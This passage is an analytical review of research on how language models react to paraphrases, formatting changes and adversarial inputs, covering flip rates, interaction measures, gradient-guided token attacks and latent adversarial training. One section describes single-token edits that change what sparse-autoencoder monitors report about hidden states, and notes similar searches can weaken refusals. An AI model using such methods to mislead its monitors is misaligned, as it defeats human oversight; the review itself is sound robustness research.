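The similarity was almost 0 at the input, rose to a fairly stable level in the middle layers and dropped again at the last layer. The low similarity at the input is nearly unavoidable because the edit changes the tokens. The rise suggests that the early layers remove much of the difference, although raw cosine similarity would also rise if the middle layers added a large shared component to all states.

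Two spacing rules were exceptions. When "()" became "( )" or ")." became ") .", the similarity stayed low in the middle layers as well. A shared component can't explain this difference, because it would have raised the similarity for these rules too. According to Li and colleagues, the model represents the two versions as semantically different, and these are also the rules that models are most sensitive to.

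That match holds for only one of the two edits. Splitting "()" was among the most disruptive edits, but Li and colleagues don't list splitting ")." among them. On average, splitting ")." lowered accuracy on Java by 0.16 percentage points, and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B scored 70.41% both before and after. Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right could have cancelled out, but low similarity in the middle layers is at best an uncertain sign that the result will change. Of the spacing patterns that the researchers counted on GitHub, the two that these edits produce, "( )" and ") .", were the rarest relative to their normal forms. The layers may therefore be worst at repairing sequences that the model hardly ever saw in training.

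Li and colleagues also subtracted the state before each edit from the state after it, at a middle layer, and plotted the differences in two dimensions. Differences from the same rule clustered together, which they take as confirmation that middle layers represent semantic information well. But the rules don't change what a program does, so the clusters are better evidence that these layers still encode how the program is formatted. This is compatible with a high cosine similarity, because a state can move a short way in a consistent direction. They suggest that such directions might help to correct for the edits, but they didn't test this.

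### The same output from different interactions

A model can give the same answer to two versions of a prompt while combining the words differently. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this by hiding words from the model and recording how its output changes.

Their output score is the log-odds of the correct answer, v = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the model's probability for the correct token. An interaction is the part of this score that a set of words contributes only when all of them are visible. For a set S, it is

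I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |R|) v(R)

where the sum runs over every subset R of S, including the empty one, and v(R) is the score when only the words in R are visible. For two words, this is the score with both visible, minus the scores with each one alone, plus the score with neither. In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" together mean "beginner", which neither word means by itself.

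Suppose a model has to complete a sentence about this man with "beginner", and someone changes the capitalisation of the instructions. The scores might be as follows:

| Visible words | Original instructions | Changed capitals |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| "green" only | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| "hand" only | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| both | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Interaction of "green" and "hand" | 1.2 | −0.2 |

With both words visible, the model gives "beginner" a probability of 82% under either set of instructions. Under the first set, this probability depends on the combination of the two words. Under the second, each word raises the probability separately, and both together raise it by less than the sum of their separate effects. A test of the final answer alone would miss this difference.

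Qin and colleagues tested a model on a multiple-choice question that asked which animal does not lay eggs. Each of the 13 words in the question and its options could be hidden or left visible, which gives 8,192 combinations, while the surrounding template stayed in place. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template changed the model's answer from dogs, which is correct, to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed (from 0.62 to 0.61), but the one among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

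The answer also changed in this case, but interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Qin and colleagues called an interaction unstable if its sign reversed or its size more than doubled or fell by more than half. They counted only interactions above a minimum size, since most of the thousands of combinations have almost no effect. In individual cases where the output stayed the same, 60% to 80% of these interactions were unstable. Across the whole dataset, when the output changed, only 2.7% to 6.8% were stable.

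They then scored 50 open-weight models using five templates that differed in capitals, colons and the punctuation after option letters. For each interaction, with values a and b under two templates, they calculated

|a − b| / ((|a| + |b|) / 2)

and averaged the results. The score is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if every interaction reverses its sign. It ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even the lowest score is high, since an interaction that kept its sign would have to change more than fourfold to reach it.

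The method may overstate instability. Its score is relative, so an interaction that falls from just above the minimum size to almost nothing counts nearly as much as one that reverses at full strength. The method also replaces masked words with padding or "unknown" tokens, and a prompt full of these tokens may produce erratic output for reasons that have little to do with the original question. The interactions are calculated only from outputs, so they describe how the model's answer depends on combinations of words but don't locate the change in any hidden state.

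Comparisons between models are more informative, because these problems affect all of them. Interactions were more stable in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, and in larger models than in smaller ones from the same series. They were less stable in mixture-of-experts models than in ordinary ones, even with a similar number of active parameters. Qin and colleagues suggest this is because a change in the template can send tokens to different experts. Adding one worked example to the prompt improved stability a lot, and further examples helped less. These factors mainly stabilised interactions among a few words, while those among many words remained unstable. The same patterns appeared with open-ended questions and full paraphrases.

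### How often rewording changes a decision

*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models reverse a decision when the framing changes but the facts stay the same. Its benchmark has 24,070 two-option scenarios, including moral dilemmas, medical triage and US Supreme Court cases. The first kind of reframing highlights certain values, so "a post with harmful ideology" might become "a contested idea raising an open debate". The second emphasises short-term or long-term consequences, and the third describes an option more vividly.

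Any rewording can change an answer, so they also tested paraphrases without a new frame, made by translating a scenario into another language and back. The table shows the percentage of decisions that flipped, with the rate for these paraphrases in brackets.

| Framing | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 39.9 (18.0) | 36.3 (21.4) | 47.2 (21.5) |
| Time | 30.2 (23.3) | 23.0 (15.9) | 37.9 (19.8) |
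| Vividness | 17.4 (18.5) | 8.6 (11.3) | 14.0 (14.0) |

Plain paraphrases flipped 11% to 23% of decisions, and vivid descriptions flipped no more than that. The value and time frames clearly flipped more. Hwang and colleagues designed each frame to favour the option that the model had originally rejected, which made this effect easier to find, whereas a paraphrase favours neither option. The rates for frames therefore show how often a decision flips when the frame favours the other option, and a frame chosen at random would probably flip fewer decisions.

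Some of the frames also seem to change the facts. In one example, money for a community's "immediate needs" becomes money for its "enduring needs", which is a different policy. The effect of time was strongest in medical triage, where it flipped 78.8% of Llama's decisions. How soon a patient needs help is relevant to triage, so some of these flips may be sensible. A language model rated how well the frames preserved the facts at 4.4 out of 5 or higher on average, but it agreed only moderately with human raters on this point.

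The paraphrase rate is a useful baseline, but it doesn't just reflect noise from close decisions. Hwang and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt and took the majority, so they could check whether a flip came with a large shift in how often the model chose each option. In the value condition, large shifts accounted for only 3.9 of Llama's 18.0 percentage points of paraphrase flips, but 17.1 of Mistral's 21.4 and 17.8 of Qwen's 21.5. Paraphrasing evidently moved Mistral and Qwen from one fairly firm choice to another.

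Hwang and colleagues applied the logit lens at the answer position to find where in the network the decisions diverge. For framed prompts, the gap between cases that flipped and cases that didn't was close to zero in the early and middle layers and grew sharply in the last few. They conclude that framing acts mainly in late layers, but an early layer could encode the frame in directions the logit lens doesn't pick up.

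They also tried to reduce the flips by combining a system prompt about the model's values with edits to the hidden states about two thirds of the way through the network. The edits moved the states towards a direction associated with the model's values and removed directions that varied with time frames and vividness. The overall flip rate fell from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral and from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen. A generic system prompt about values, without the edits, lowered the rate to 20.8% in Llama and 22.0% in Qwen, so the edits had a substantial additional benefit only in Llama.

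### Wrong answers and wrong formats

A paraphrase can change the form of an answer without changing its content. *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse* (Liu and Meng, 2026) tested five compact models from 2025 on 150 queries that asked for a bare label or a single option. The models ran at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the output. Rewording the prompts often caused the models to reply in conversational prose instead. According to an automated news summary, PulseAugur's *LLMs fail to maintain output format when prompts are paraphrased*, about 78% of replies to reworded prompts broke the expected format.

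A person can still find the answer in a sentence of prose, but a program that checks for the single letter "B" may record an error. A benchmark that scores answers this way will count a change of format as a change of answer.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that the scoring method accounts for much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier research. They tested seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini, on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, and scored the answers in two ways. The traditional method for multiple-choice questions picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. This can go wrong if a template leads the model to begin with "The answer is", because the probability of an immediate "B" then has little to do with the answer it would eventually give. In the second method, the model answers freely and another language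 model judges whether the answer is correct.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under the traditional method ranged from 25% to 90% across templates. With the judge, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to about 0.5. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, which can't be right, since 12 values with that range have a standard deviation of at least 3.5.) The ranking of the four open-weight models also became more consistent. The average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings. On GPQA Diamond, a harder science test, the correlation for the same models rose less, from 0.15 to 0.50.

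This is strong evidence that many reported swings in accuracy come from the scoring method, but weaker evidence that models answer each question consistently. If a model answers the first 80 of 100 questions correctly with one template and the last 80 correctly with another, its accuracy is 80% both times, but the results for 40 questions differ.

The human check by Hua and colleagues shows that individual results do change with the template. Annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Overall, the model was either always right or always wrong on 73% of the questions. The template changed the result for the other 27%, and for 48% of the questions on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues present the 73% as evidence of stability, which is reasonable for a benchmark average, but a user who asks a question once may care more about the 27%. These figures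 aren't comparable to the paraphrase rates of Hwang and colleagues, because 12 templates offer many more chances for a change than a single paraphrase. A deliberate search for the worst paraphrase offers even more chances.

The objection hardly applies to the code experiments, where the tests run the program regardless of how the model phrased its reply. It applies more to the interaction scores, which depend on the probability of one answer token. Doubling the colon after "Answer" could make the model less likely to give the letter immediately, which would change the scores even if its eventual answer stayed the same.

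Faulty paraphrases can also inflate the rates. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), annotators checked paraphrases written by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 and accepted between 33% and 92% of them, depending on the type of change and the model that wrote them. Some were rejected for sounding unrealistic, so the share that changed the meaning is smaller than the share rejected. One paraphrase replaced "calm" with "pacify" but kept the words that followed, producing "trying to pacify the NAME2 down". A model that reacts to such a sentence isn't necessarily sensitive to ordinary rewording.

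None of these rates comes from a 2026 frontier model. The closed models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025 and are mostly small versions, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-4o is an exception, and *When Format Changes Meaning*, by Kang, Baek and colleagues, reports that it still gave inconsistent answers after minor format changes. Newer and larger models may well be more stable, since larger models were less sensitive in the interaction study and less sensitive to spacing in the code experiments. But Hwang and colleagues found an average flip rate of 86.1% in Llama-3.1-70B, far above that of the 8B version, so extrapolating from size alone would be risky.

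## Inputs chosen to make the model fail

Suppose each paraphrase of a prompt has a 10% chance of changing a model's answer, independently of the others. Someone who tries ten paraphrases will then find at least one that changes the answer 65% of the time. In general, if the chance per paraphrase is p, the chance of at least one change in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If the hidden states of ten paraphrases lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 from the original's, the average distance is 5.5, but a search for the most distant paraphrase finds the one at 10. So paraphrases can be close to the original on average even when the most distant one is far away.

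Some researchers look for failures by generating a set of natural paraphrases and picking the one the model handles worst. Others use an algorithm to replace characters or tokens, often without preserving the meaning. Both methods produce text that a user could type. A third approach changes the hidden states directly. The resulting states usually don't correspond to any prompt, so the results are evidence of how the later layers respond to a vector, but not of what a user could make the model do.

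### One paraphrase or the worst of five

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write paraphrases that lead other models to wrong answers. In the first stage, it received a reward for paraphrases that DeepSeek-V3 judged to keep the question's meaning, and a larger reward if they also differed from its other attempts. In the second stage, it received a reward only if the paraphrase also made a copy of Qwen2.5-3B give a wrong or imprecise answer.

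They then tested eight models on factual questions that each model had answered correctly in the original wording. The models ran without random sampling, so any change in answer was due to the new wording. The table gives results for four of the models on SimpleQuestions, a set of 9,910 questions about single facts. The last column was calculated with the formula above, using the one-paraphrase error rate as p and k = 5.

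| Model | Correct in the original wording | Wrong after one paraphrase | Wrong after at least one of five | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.3% | 40.1% | 86.7% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.1% | 34.8% | 71.1% | 88.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.4% | 39.8% | 51.4% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5 | 54.9% | 9.9% | 26.0% | 40.7% |

The worst-of-five rates are all below the expected ones because errors cluster on certain questions. This is most noticeable in DeepSeek-V3, where a single paraphrase already exposes most of the questions the model can fail on, so four more add little. GPT-5 makes far fewer errors, but five paraphrases expose more than two and a half times as many vulnerable questions as one does. An average over single paraphrases would therefore understate the effect of a search much more for GPT-5 than for DeepSeek-V3.

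Yu and colleagues interpret such errors as a sign that the model has the relevant knowledge but can't use it reliably. That is probably true of some questions, but the smaller models answered only a fifth to a quarter correctly to begin with. Some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which almost any change of wording can turn into wrong answers.

It's also unclear how much it helped to train the generator to cause errors. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the trained generator caused errors on 45.5% of the questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly, up from 30.3% before training. But an error counts only if the paraphrase keeps the question's meaning, and training raised the share of paraphrases that did so from 65% to 87%. Among those paraphrases, the error rate rose only from about 47% to 52%. Without any special training, DeepSeek-V3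 did slightly better than the trained generator with one paraphrase per question (50.8%) and almost as well with five (84.5% against 85.8%).

All the generators had the same prompt, with instructions to use confusing styles such as double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. These paraphrases are therefore harder than most rewordings a user would write by accident. In a check on 100 questions, human annotators found that 83% of single paraphrases kept the original meaning, so DeepSeek-V3 may have let through some that didn't.

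### Distance and lost quality

Finding the paraphrase a model handles worst normally means running the model on every candidate. *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) tested whether the distance between hidden states could identify that paraphrase in advance. It used RobustAlpaca, a benchmark of 100 user queries. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each query, and human annotators checked them.

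Llama-2-13b-chat answered all the versions of each query, and a reward model, trained to rate the quality of answers, scored the responses. For some queries, the best response scored twice as high as the worst. The last token's hidden state after layer 20 of 40 represented each version, and the distance between two versions was the Euclidean distance between these states.

The average distance from a query to its worst paraphrase, the one with the lowest-scoring response, was larger than the average distance between two paraphrases of the same query, and the difference was statistically significant. The distance to the worst paraphrase also correlated with the drop in response quality from the original to that paraphrase (Spearman rank correlation 0.36).

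The rank correlation of 0.36 means the distance accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ranks of quality loss (0.36² ≈ 0.13). With just 100 queries, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.5.

The comparison of distances is also weaker than it looks, because it compares one extreme case per query with an average. Fu and Barez picked that case by response quality, not by distance, which would have guaranteed an above-average result. But one distance is measured from the original query, while the other is between two paraphrases, both written by GPT-4. If GPT-4's paraphrases resemble each other in style, the original will be farther from all of them, including the harmless ones. A better baseline would be the distance from the original to its other nine paraphrases.

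Selection also affects the correlation, because each query contributes only one point, whose quality loss is the largest of ten possible losses. Suppose all ten paraphrases of one query lie at distance 20 and cause large losses, while all ten paraphrases of another lie at distance 5 and cause small ones. Distance then predicts which query is more fragile, but it can't distinguish among the ten paraphrases of either query. The reported correlation doesn't rule out this pattern. In earlier work, the RobustAlpaca team found that neither the model's own preferences nor the probability it gave a prompt could reliably identify the worst version.

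Yu and colleagues also measured distances, using the last token's state after layer 18 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B. They compared each original question with its paraphrase, first alone and then with the model's answers attached. With the answers attached, paraphrases that caused errors were farther from their originals than harmless paraphrases were. This difference would be expected even if the questions themselves were equally close, because the last token is part of the answer, and a harmless paraphrase usually gets the same answer as the original while a harmful one gets a different answer. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether the harmful wording moved the hidden state before the model answered.

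Their case studies avoid this problem by examining the state just before the answer. In one, the correct answer was "Greek", but two paraphrases of the question led the model to answer "film" and "English". The logit lens showed the preference for "Greek" growing in later layers under the original wording, while under each paraphrase the late layers shifted towards the wrong answer. This pattern resembles the late divergence Hwang and colleagues found when they reframed decisions, but it rests on a handful of examples.

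### From one character to a third of the tokens

Trying paraphrases one at a time is slow. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) showed in *HotFlip* that someone with access to a model's weights can estimate the effect of every possible character change at once. They attacked a classifier that read news articles character by character and sorted them into four categories.

Their method represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the character. Let J be the classifier's loss, which is high when it gives the correct category a low probability. The gradient of J gives a number g for every character that could appear at every position. Replacing character a with character b changes the loss by roughly

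g(b) − g(a)

If g is −0.2 for the current letter and 0.9 for a candidate, the swap should raise the loss by about 1.1. One forward and one backward pass through the classifier provide all these estimates. To change several characters, the method keeps the most promising partial solutions and extends them step by step.

Changing "mood" to "mooP" in one article switched the classifier's label from "World" with 57% confidence to "Science and Technology" with 95%. On average, the attack needed to change about 4% of an article's characters. The changes hardly altered the meaning for human readers, whose accuracy on the same task fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%.

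Ebrahimi and colleagues also looked at how changing one character affected the classifier's vector for a word. The vector for "pas!t" was closest to those for "pasturing", "pasture" and "pastor", and the one for "loral" was closest to those for "moral" and "coral". They selected examples in which the original word was no longer among the five nearest neighbours, so these don't indicate how often a small change of spelling moves a word next to unrelated ones.

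Attacks that replaced whole words were much less successful when they had to preserve meaning. Each replacement had to be the same part of speech as the original and have a similar vector, and common function words such as "the" could not be replaced. With one or two replacements, the attack then worked on only 41 film reviews, or 2% of those that a different classifier had labelled correctly. This figure doesn't apply to modern language models, which are much larger and do more varied tasks, but it shows how much an attack can depend on being free to change the meaning.

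Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, applied a similar search to six decoder-only models (four versions of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5), all with about 1.5 billion parameters or fewer. They chose random positions in 300 Wikipedia passages. At each position, they used the gradient to shortlist 50 replacement tokens, tried them all and kept the one that raised the model's loss the most, if any did. As a control, they put a random token at every position the attack had changed.

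This design separates the choice of replacement token from the number and position of the edits. In the smallest GPT-2, the loss was 3.92 per token on clean text. When the search could change up to 30% of the tokens, the loss rose to 8.52 with random replacements and 11.03 with optimised ones. The model thus gave the average token about a 2% chance on clean text, 0.02% with random replacements and 0.002% with optimised ones. Optimised replacements also raised the loss more than random ones in the other five models and when the search could change only 5% of the tokens.

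A longer shortlist made the attack stronger. The loss in GPT-2 rose from 8.91 with one candidate per position, which was not much above the random control, to 11.65 with 100 candidates. Most of the attack's advantage over random replacement therefore came from having more candidates to choose from.

In the smallest GPT-2, optimised replacements at the 30% setting also made the hidden states less similar to the clean ones than random replacements did. Chan and colleagues measured similarity using CKA at each of the 12 layers, after removing the five coordinates that varied most. Replacing a token doesn't shift the others, so the researchers could match the states position by position. At the same setting, optimised replacements caused a larger rise than random ones in intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many directions neighbouring states spread out in.

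This is good evidence that the search finds tokens that disrupt the model's computation more than random tokens do, but it isn't evidence about paraphrases. A passage with nearly a third of its tokens replaced no longer has its original meaning, so its hidden states should change a lot even in a model that represented meaning perfectly. Part of the rise in loss may also be trivial, because the formula for the loss appears to include the replaced tokens themselves, and the search favours tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

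The full range of ordinary edits is harder to compare layer by layer because typos change the number of tokens, so the comparison matches states at positions that no longer correspond. Chan and colleagues found the lowest similarity for random character changes and keyboard typos, while shuffling tokens within a stretch of text preserved much more. Misalignment may explain some of this apparent separation.

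### Changing which concepts a tool detects

Input changes can also mislead people who monitor a model's hidden states. One common monitoring tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a hidden state down into a few components from a large dictionary. For a hidden state h, it computes

z = φ(Wh + b)

where W and b are learned numbers and φ sets most of the results to zero. Each entry of z corresponds to one vector in the dictionary, and the sum of these vectors, weighted by z, approximately reconstructs h. Researchers look at which texts activate an entry and give it a label such as "legal language" or "sadness". The few active entries can then serve as a readable summary of the hidden state.

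Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how easily an input can change this summary. They used published autoencoders for Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B, and short texts such as news headlines and film reviews. A gradient-guided search could replace one token or add one at the end. They ran a separate search for each position and averaged the results. (Searches of this general kind can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests.)

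The main measure was concept overlap, the share of the k most active entries that two texts have in common. In the main test on Gemma2-9B, changing one token reduced a text's overlap with its original version to roughly 20% to 30%. In another test, the goal was to make the summary resemble that of an unrelated text, and the search nearly doubled the overlap between the two.

One problem with the test is that changing one token can turn a text into a lexical distractor, which shares most of the original's words but not its meaning. Li and colleagues assume that small edits change meaning only slightly, but if the search replaces the most important noun in a ten-token headline, a different set of concepts may be the correct reading of the edited headline.

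A second experiment, which used synonyms, largely avoids this problem. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 versions of each text with one word replaced by a synonym, without trying to cause a failure. The most active concepts overlapped with the original's by 66% to 73% on average, depending on the model and autoencoder, so about 30% of them changed even when the meaning probably didn't. But none of the replacements switched on or off any of the individual concepts the researchers tracked, whereas the optimised search switched off about 90% of its targets. Monitoring one strongly active concept may therefore give stable readings in everyday use and still be vulnerable to a deliberate attack.

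The hidden states may have changed much less than the concept readings. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states to detect a broad property, such as whether a review was positive. The optimised edits raised the probes' miss rate by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks don't substantially alter the model's own representations.

The probes don't fully support that conclusion, because each one checks only one property and the hidden state could have moved far in directions the probe ignores. But concept overlap can also make a small movement look large. Suppose an autoencoder keeps the two highest of four scores, 5.00, 1.02, 1.00 and 0.98. If an edit changes the second score to 0.98 and the fourth to 1.02, half the selected concepts change, although the scores are almost the same. Measuring the distance between the hidden states before and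 after each edit would help show whether the movement was large or small.

In later layers of Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B, it was easier than in earlier layers to move a text's concepts away from the original, but harder to match those of a chosen unrelated text. Li and colleagues suggest that later layers hold more abstract information spread over many concepts, so a single token can disrupt it more easily than steer it toward a chosen target. Edits found for one model also worked on others, though less well.

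### Changing the vectors themselves

A search over text can use only the starting vectors in the embedding matrix. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, removed this limit by adding a vector to the hidden states just after the embedding layer and optimising it to make the model produce a fixed sequence of randomly chosen tokens.

In Pythia 70M, an attacker who changed the starting vector of one input token could control about 24 output tokens with a 50% success rate. In the 1.4B version, the same change controlled about 120 to 130. The number of output tokens an attacker could control grew in proportion to the number of starting vectors they could change. Replacing the input tokens themselves gave far less control, and in the 70M model it took about eight replaced tokens to control a single output token.

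Fort attributes the difference in strength between the two attacks to how much information the attacker controls. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so choosing one gives the attacker about 16 bits. A starting vector in the 70M model has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. By Fort's estimate, the two attacks were equally effective per bit to within a factor of two. The difference may therefore be due more to the number of options than to any special weakness in the hidden states.

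These results don't show how close a harmful prompt is to a harmless one. The optimisation had no penalty for large changes, so the new vectors may have been far from any real token's vector, and the input text was random. In some systems, such as models that convert images or retrieved documents directly into vectors, an attacker might influence the vectors without typing text, but an ordinary chat user has no such access.

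### Training against shifted hidden states

Fu and Barez also add vectors to hidden states, but to make a model more robust. They found that the worst paraphrases tend to lie farther from the original. Their method, latent adversarial paraphrasing, builds on this by searching for distant hidden states that still lead to a good answer, rather than writing distant paraphrases.

Each training example has a query and a good response to it. The method first freezes the model's weights and adds a vector δ to the query's hidden states after one layer. It then makes δ as long as possible without changing the loss on the good response by more than a small margin ε:

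maximise ‖δ‖ subject to |J(δ) − J(0)| ≤ ε

J(δ) is the loss with the vector added, and J(0) is the loss without it. The limit is a proxy for preserved meaning, because a true paraphrase shouldn't make the right response much less probable.

To enforce the limit, the method turns it into a penalty and minimises

−‖δ‖ + λ(|J(δ) − J(0)| − ε)

In each round, a gradient step adjusts δ, then the weight λ rises if the loss has increased by more than ε and falls otherwise. After several rounds, the method freezes δ and updates the model's weights to make the good response more probable with δ in place. It mixes these updates with ordinary fine-tuning on unaltered queries.

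Limiting the loss only loosely ensures that δ preserves meaning. A long δ can satisfy the limit by pointing in directions that the later layers ignore, and there may be no actual paraphrase that produces such a state. The training curves are consistent with this, because δ kept growing steadily whether ε was 0.01 or 0.10. Standard latent adversarial training keeps δ short and makes it as harmful as possible, whereas this method makes δ long and keeps it nearly harmless, so the resulting δ may not resemble the paraphrases that cause the worst failures.

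Fu and Barez tested the method on RobustAlpaca. GPT-4o-mini estimated the probability that each response was better than GPT-4's response to the original query. The worst-case win rate is the average of each query's lowest probability. In the table, the first number in each cell is for ordinary fine-tuning and the second is for their method.

| Model | Worst-case win rate | Average win rate | Win rate on the original wording |
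|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.44 → 1.99 | 15.39 → 15.48 | 15.06 → 12.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 → 1.59 | 12.62 → 14.05 | 7.85 → 11.05 |
| Llama-2-13B (40 queries) | 0.04 → 4.01 | 13.24 → 14.08 | 12.47 → 13.31 |

In their summary, Fu and Barez report these gains as 0.5 to 4 percentage points. The gains are small in absolute terms, since even the best worst-case rate is about 4%. In Llama-3-8B, responses to the original wording also got worse. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests barely changed, so the method at least doesn't seem to damage the model.

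The gains are also hard to distinguish from noise. On 100 queries, a gain of 0.55 points means winning about half a query more. In a separate comparison on Llama-3-8B, the same method had a worst-case win rate of 4.98 instead of 1.99, a difference more than five times the gain over ordinary fine-tuning. Other methods did slightly better on the worst case in both smaller models. For Llama-3-8B, training for consistent outputs across real paraphrases gave a worst-case win rate of 3.09.

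Yu and colleagues got a larger improvement from real paraphrases, though on a different task. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the difficult paraphrases from their generator, paired with the correct answers. They then wrote eight new paraphrases of each test question and discarded any that changed the meaning.

| SimpleQuestions, paraphrases from the trained generator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single paraphrase | 21.2% | 26.4% |
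| Correct on every paraphrase of a question | 6.1% | 16.9% |
| Correct on at least one paraphrase | 38.3% | 35.4% |

Before the fine-tuning, the model could answer 38% of the questions in at least one wording but only 6% in every wording. Afterwards, it answered fewer questions correctly overall but was much more consistent across wordings. The improvement was similar when DeepSeek-V3 wrote the test paraphrases, so the model hadn't simply adapted to one generator's style. On PopQA, a different set of factual questions, the share it answered correctly in every paraphrase rose from 3.8% to 8.1%.

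The missing control is a model fine-tuned on the same questions in their original wording. Fine-tuning on any version of SimpleQuestions could teach a model what form the answers should take, such as a broad genre instead of a specific one, and that alone could make its answers more consistent. Without this control, it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the difficult paraphrases.

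## Does distance between hidden states cause the output to change?

Paraphrases that a model handles badly tend to lie somewhat farther from the original prompt, with a correlation of 0.36 in the experiment by Fu and Barez. Distance could cause the change in output, or something else, such as an unfamiliar word, could cause both. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, argue that distance is a cause. They support this with a mathematical bound, measurements at every layer, and an experiment that overwrites one prompt's hidden state with another's.

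The experiments used 11 small models, the largest with about 4 billion parameters: three sizes each of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen1.5, and two of Llama 3.2. The inputs included 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests, with every question put into 12 templates. One template is just the question, the options and "Answer:", while another first tells the model that it is a very helpful AI assistant. The experiments also used 500 open-ended instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

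### From distance to a bound

Take one layer, and let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two versions of a question. The formulas use a single vector per prompt, presumably the last token's state. Let f(h) be the log probability of the correct option when the state at that layer is h. The gradient g shows how fast f changes as each coordinate of h₀ changes. For a small enough difference between the states, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

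f(h₁) − f(h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀) = ‖g‖ ‖h₁ − h₀‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the gradient and the difference. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the change in log probability is at most about

‖g‖ ‖h₁ − h₀‖

Liu and Chu computed this product at each layer. In Llama 3.2 3B, on a set of science questions, the gradient's norm was higher in early layers than in late ones, while the distance grew from almost 0 to about 70. The product rose with depth in all 11 models and on every dataset. They conclude that language models move the hidden states of paraphrases apart, which allows their outputs to differ.

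The actual change can be much smaller than the bound, because the bound leaves out the cosine between the gradient and the difference between the hidden states. Suppose the gradient's norm is 0.05 and the distance is 70. The bound is then 3.5 nats (units of natural-log probability), enough to multiply or divide the correct option's probability by about 33. But if the cosine is 0.01, the change is only 0.035 nats, which alters that probability by less than 4%. A cosine that small wouldn't be unusual, since hidden states in Llama 3.2 3B have 3,072 coordinates, and two random directions in a space of that size have an average absolute cosine of about 0.014.

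### What the bound leaves open

A bound that rises with depth doesn't show that the outputs differ more, because the gap in log probability between two prompts is the same whichever layer is used to compute the bound. Suppose the gap is 1 nat and the bound grows from 2 nats at an early layer to 10 at a late one. As far as the linear approximation holds, the cosine falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so a smaller share of the difference between the states lies in the direction that affects the answer. This is nearly the opposite of what Liu and Chu conclude.

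One of their own checks supports this. They repeated the calculation for tokens that couldn't be the answer, using random digits from 0 to 9. The choice of token doesn't change the two hidden states or the distance between them. Yet the actual gap in log probability was much smaller for digits than for answer options, even though the bound was higher.

The product bounds only the linear approximation, so the log probability can change by more. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, and the hidden state is a single number x, the first token's logit minus the second's. At x = 6, the first token has a probability of 99.75%, and the gradient of its log probability is 0.0025. Moving to x = −6 covers a distance of 12, so the product is 0.03 nats, but the log probability falls by 6 nats. A guaranteed bound would use the largest gradient anywhere on the line between the two states instead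 of the gradient at one end. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors, and they plan to add higher-order terms.

Real models seem to behave somewhat like this example. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved step by step from one prompt's hidden state to another's, just after the first layer, and recorded the output. The output hardly changed over wide regions, then changed sharply at a boundary. The boundaries were sharper in larger models and after more training, and dissimilar prompts lay in different regions. If the same holds for paraphrases, a short move across a boundary could change the answer more than a long move within one region.

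Most rewordings don't seem to change the output. According to *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models gave the same answer to every paraphrase of an average of about 70% to 85% of benchmark questions. Different prompts almost never have identical final hidden states, so the paraphrases' states were some distance apart in nearly all of these cases too.

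Liu and Chu also compared the bound with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of sensitivity. For each question, the score is the share of template pairs in which one template leads to a correct answer and the other to a wrong one. Twelve templates make 66 pairs. A model that is right with 11 templates scores 11/66, or 0.17, and one that is right with six scores 36/66, or 0.55, the highest possible score. A model that is always wrong scores 0, even if it picks different wrong options.

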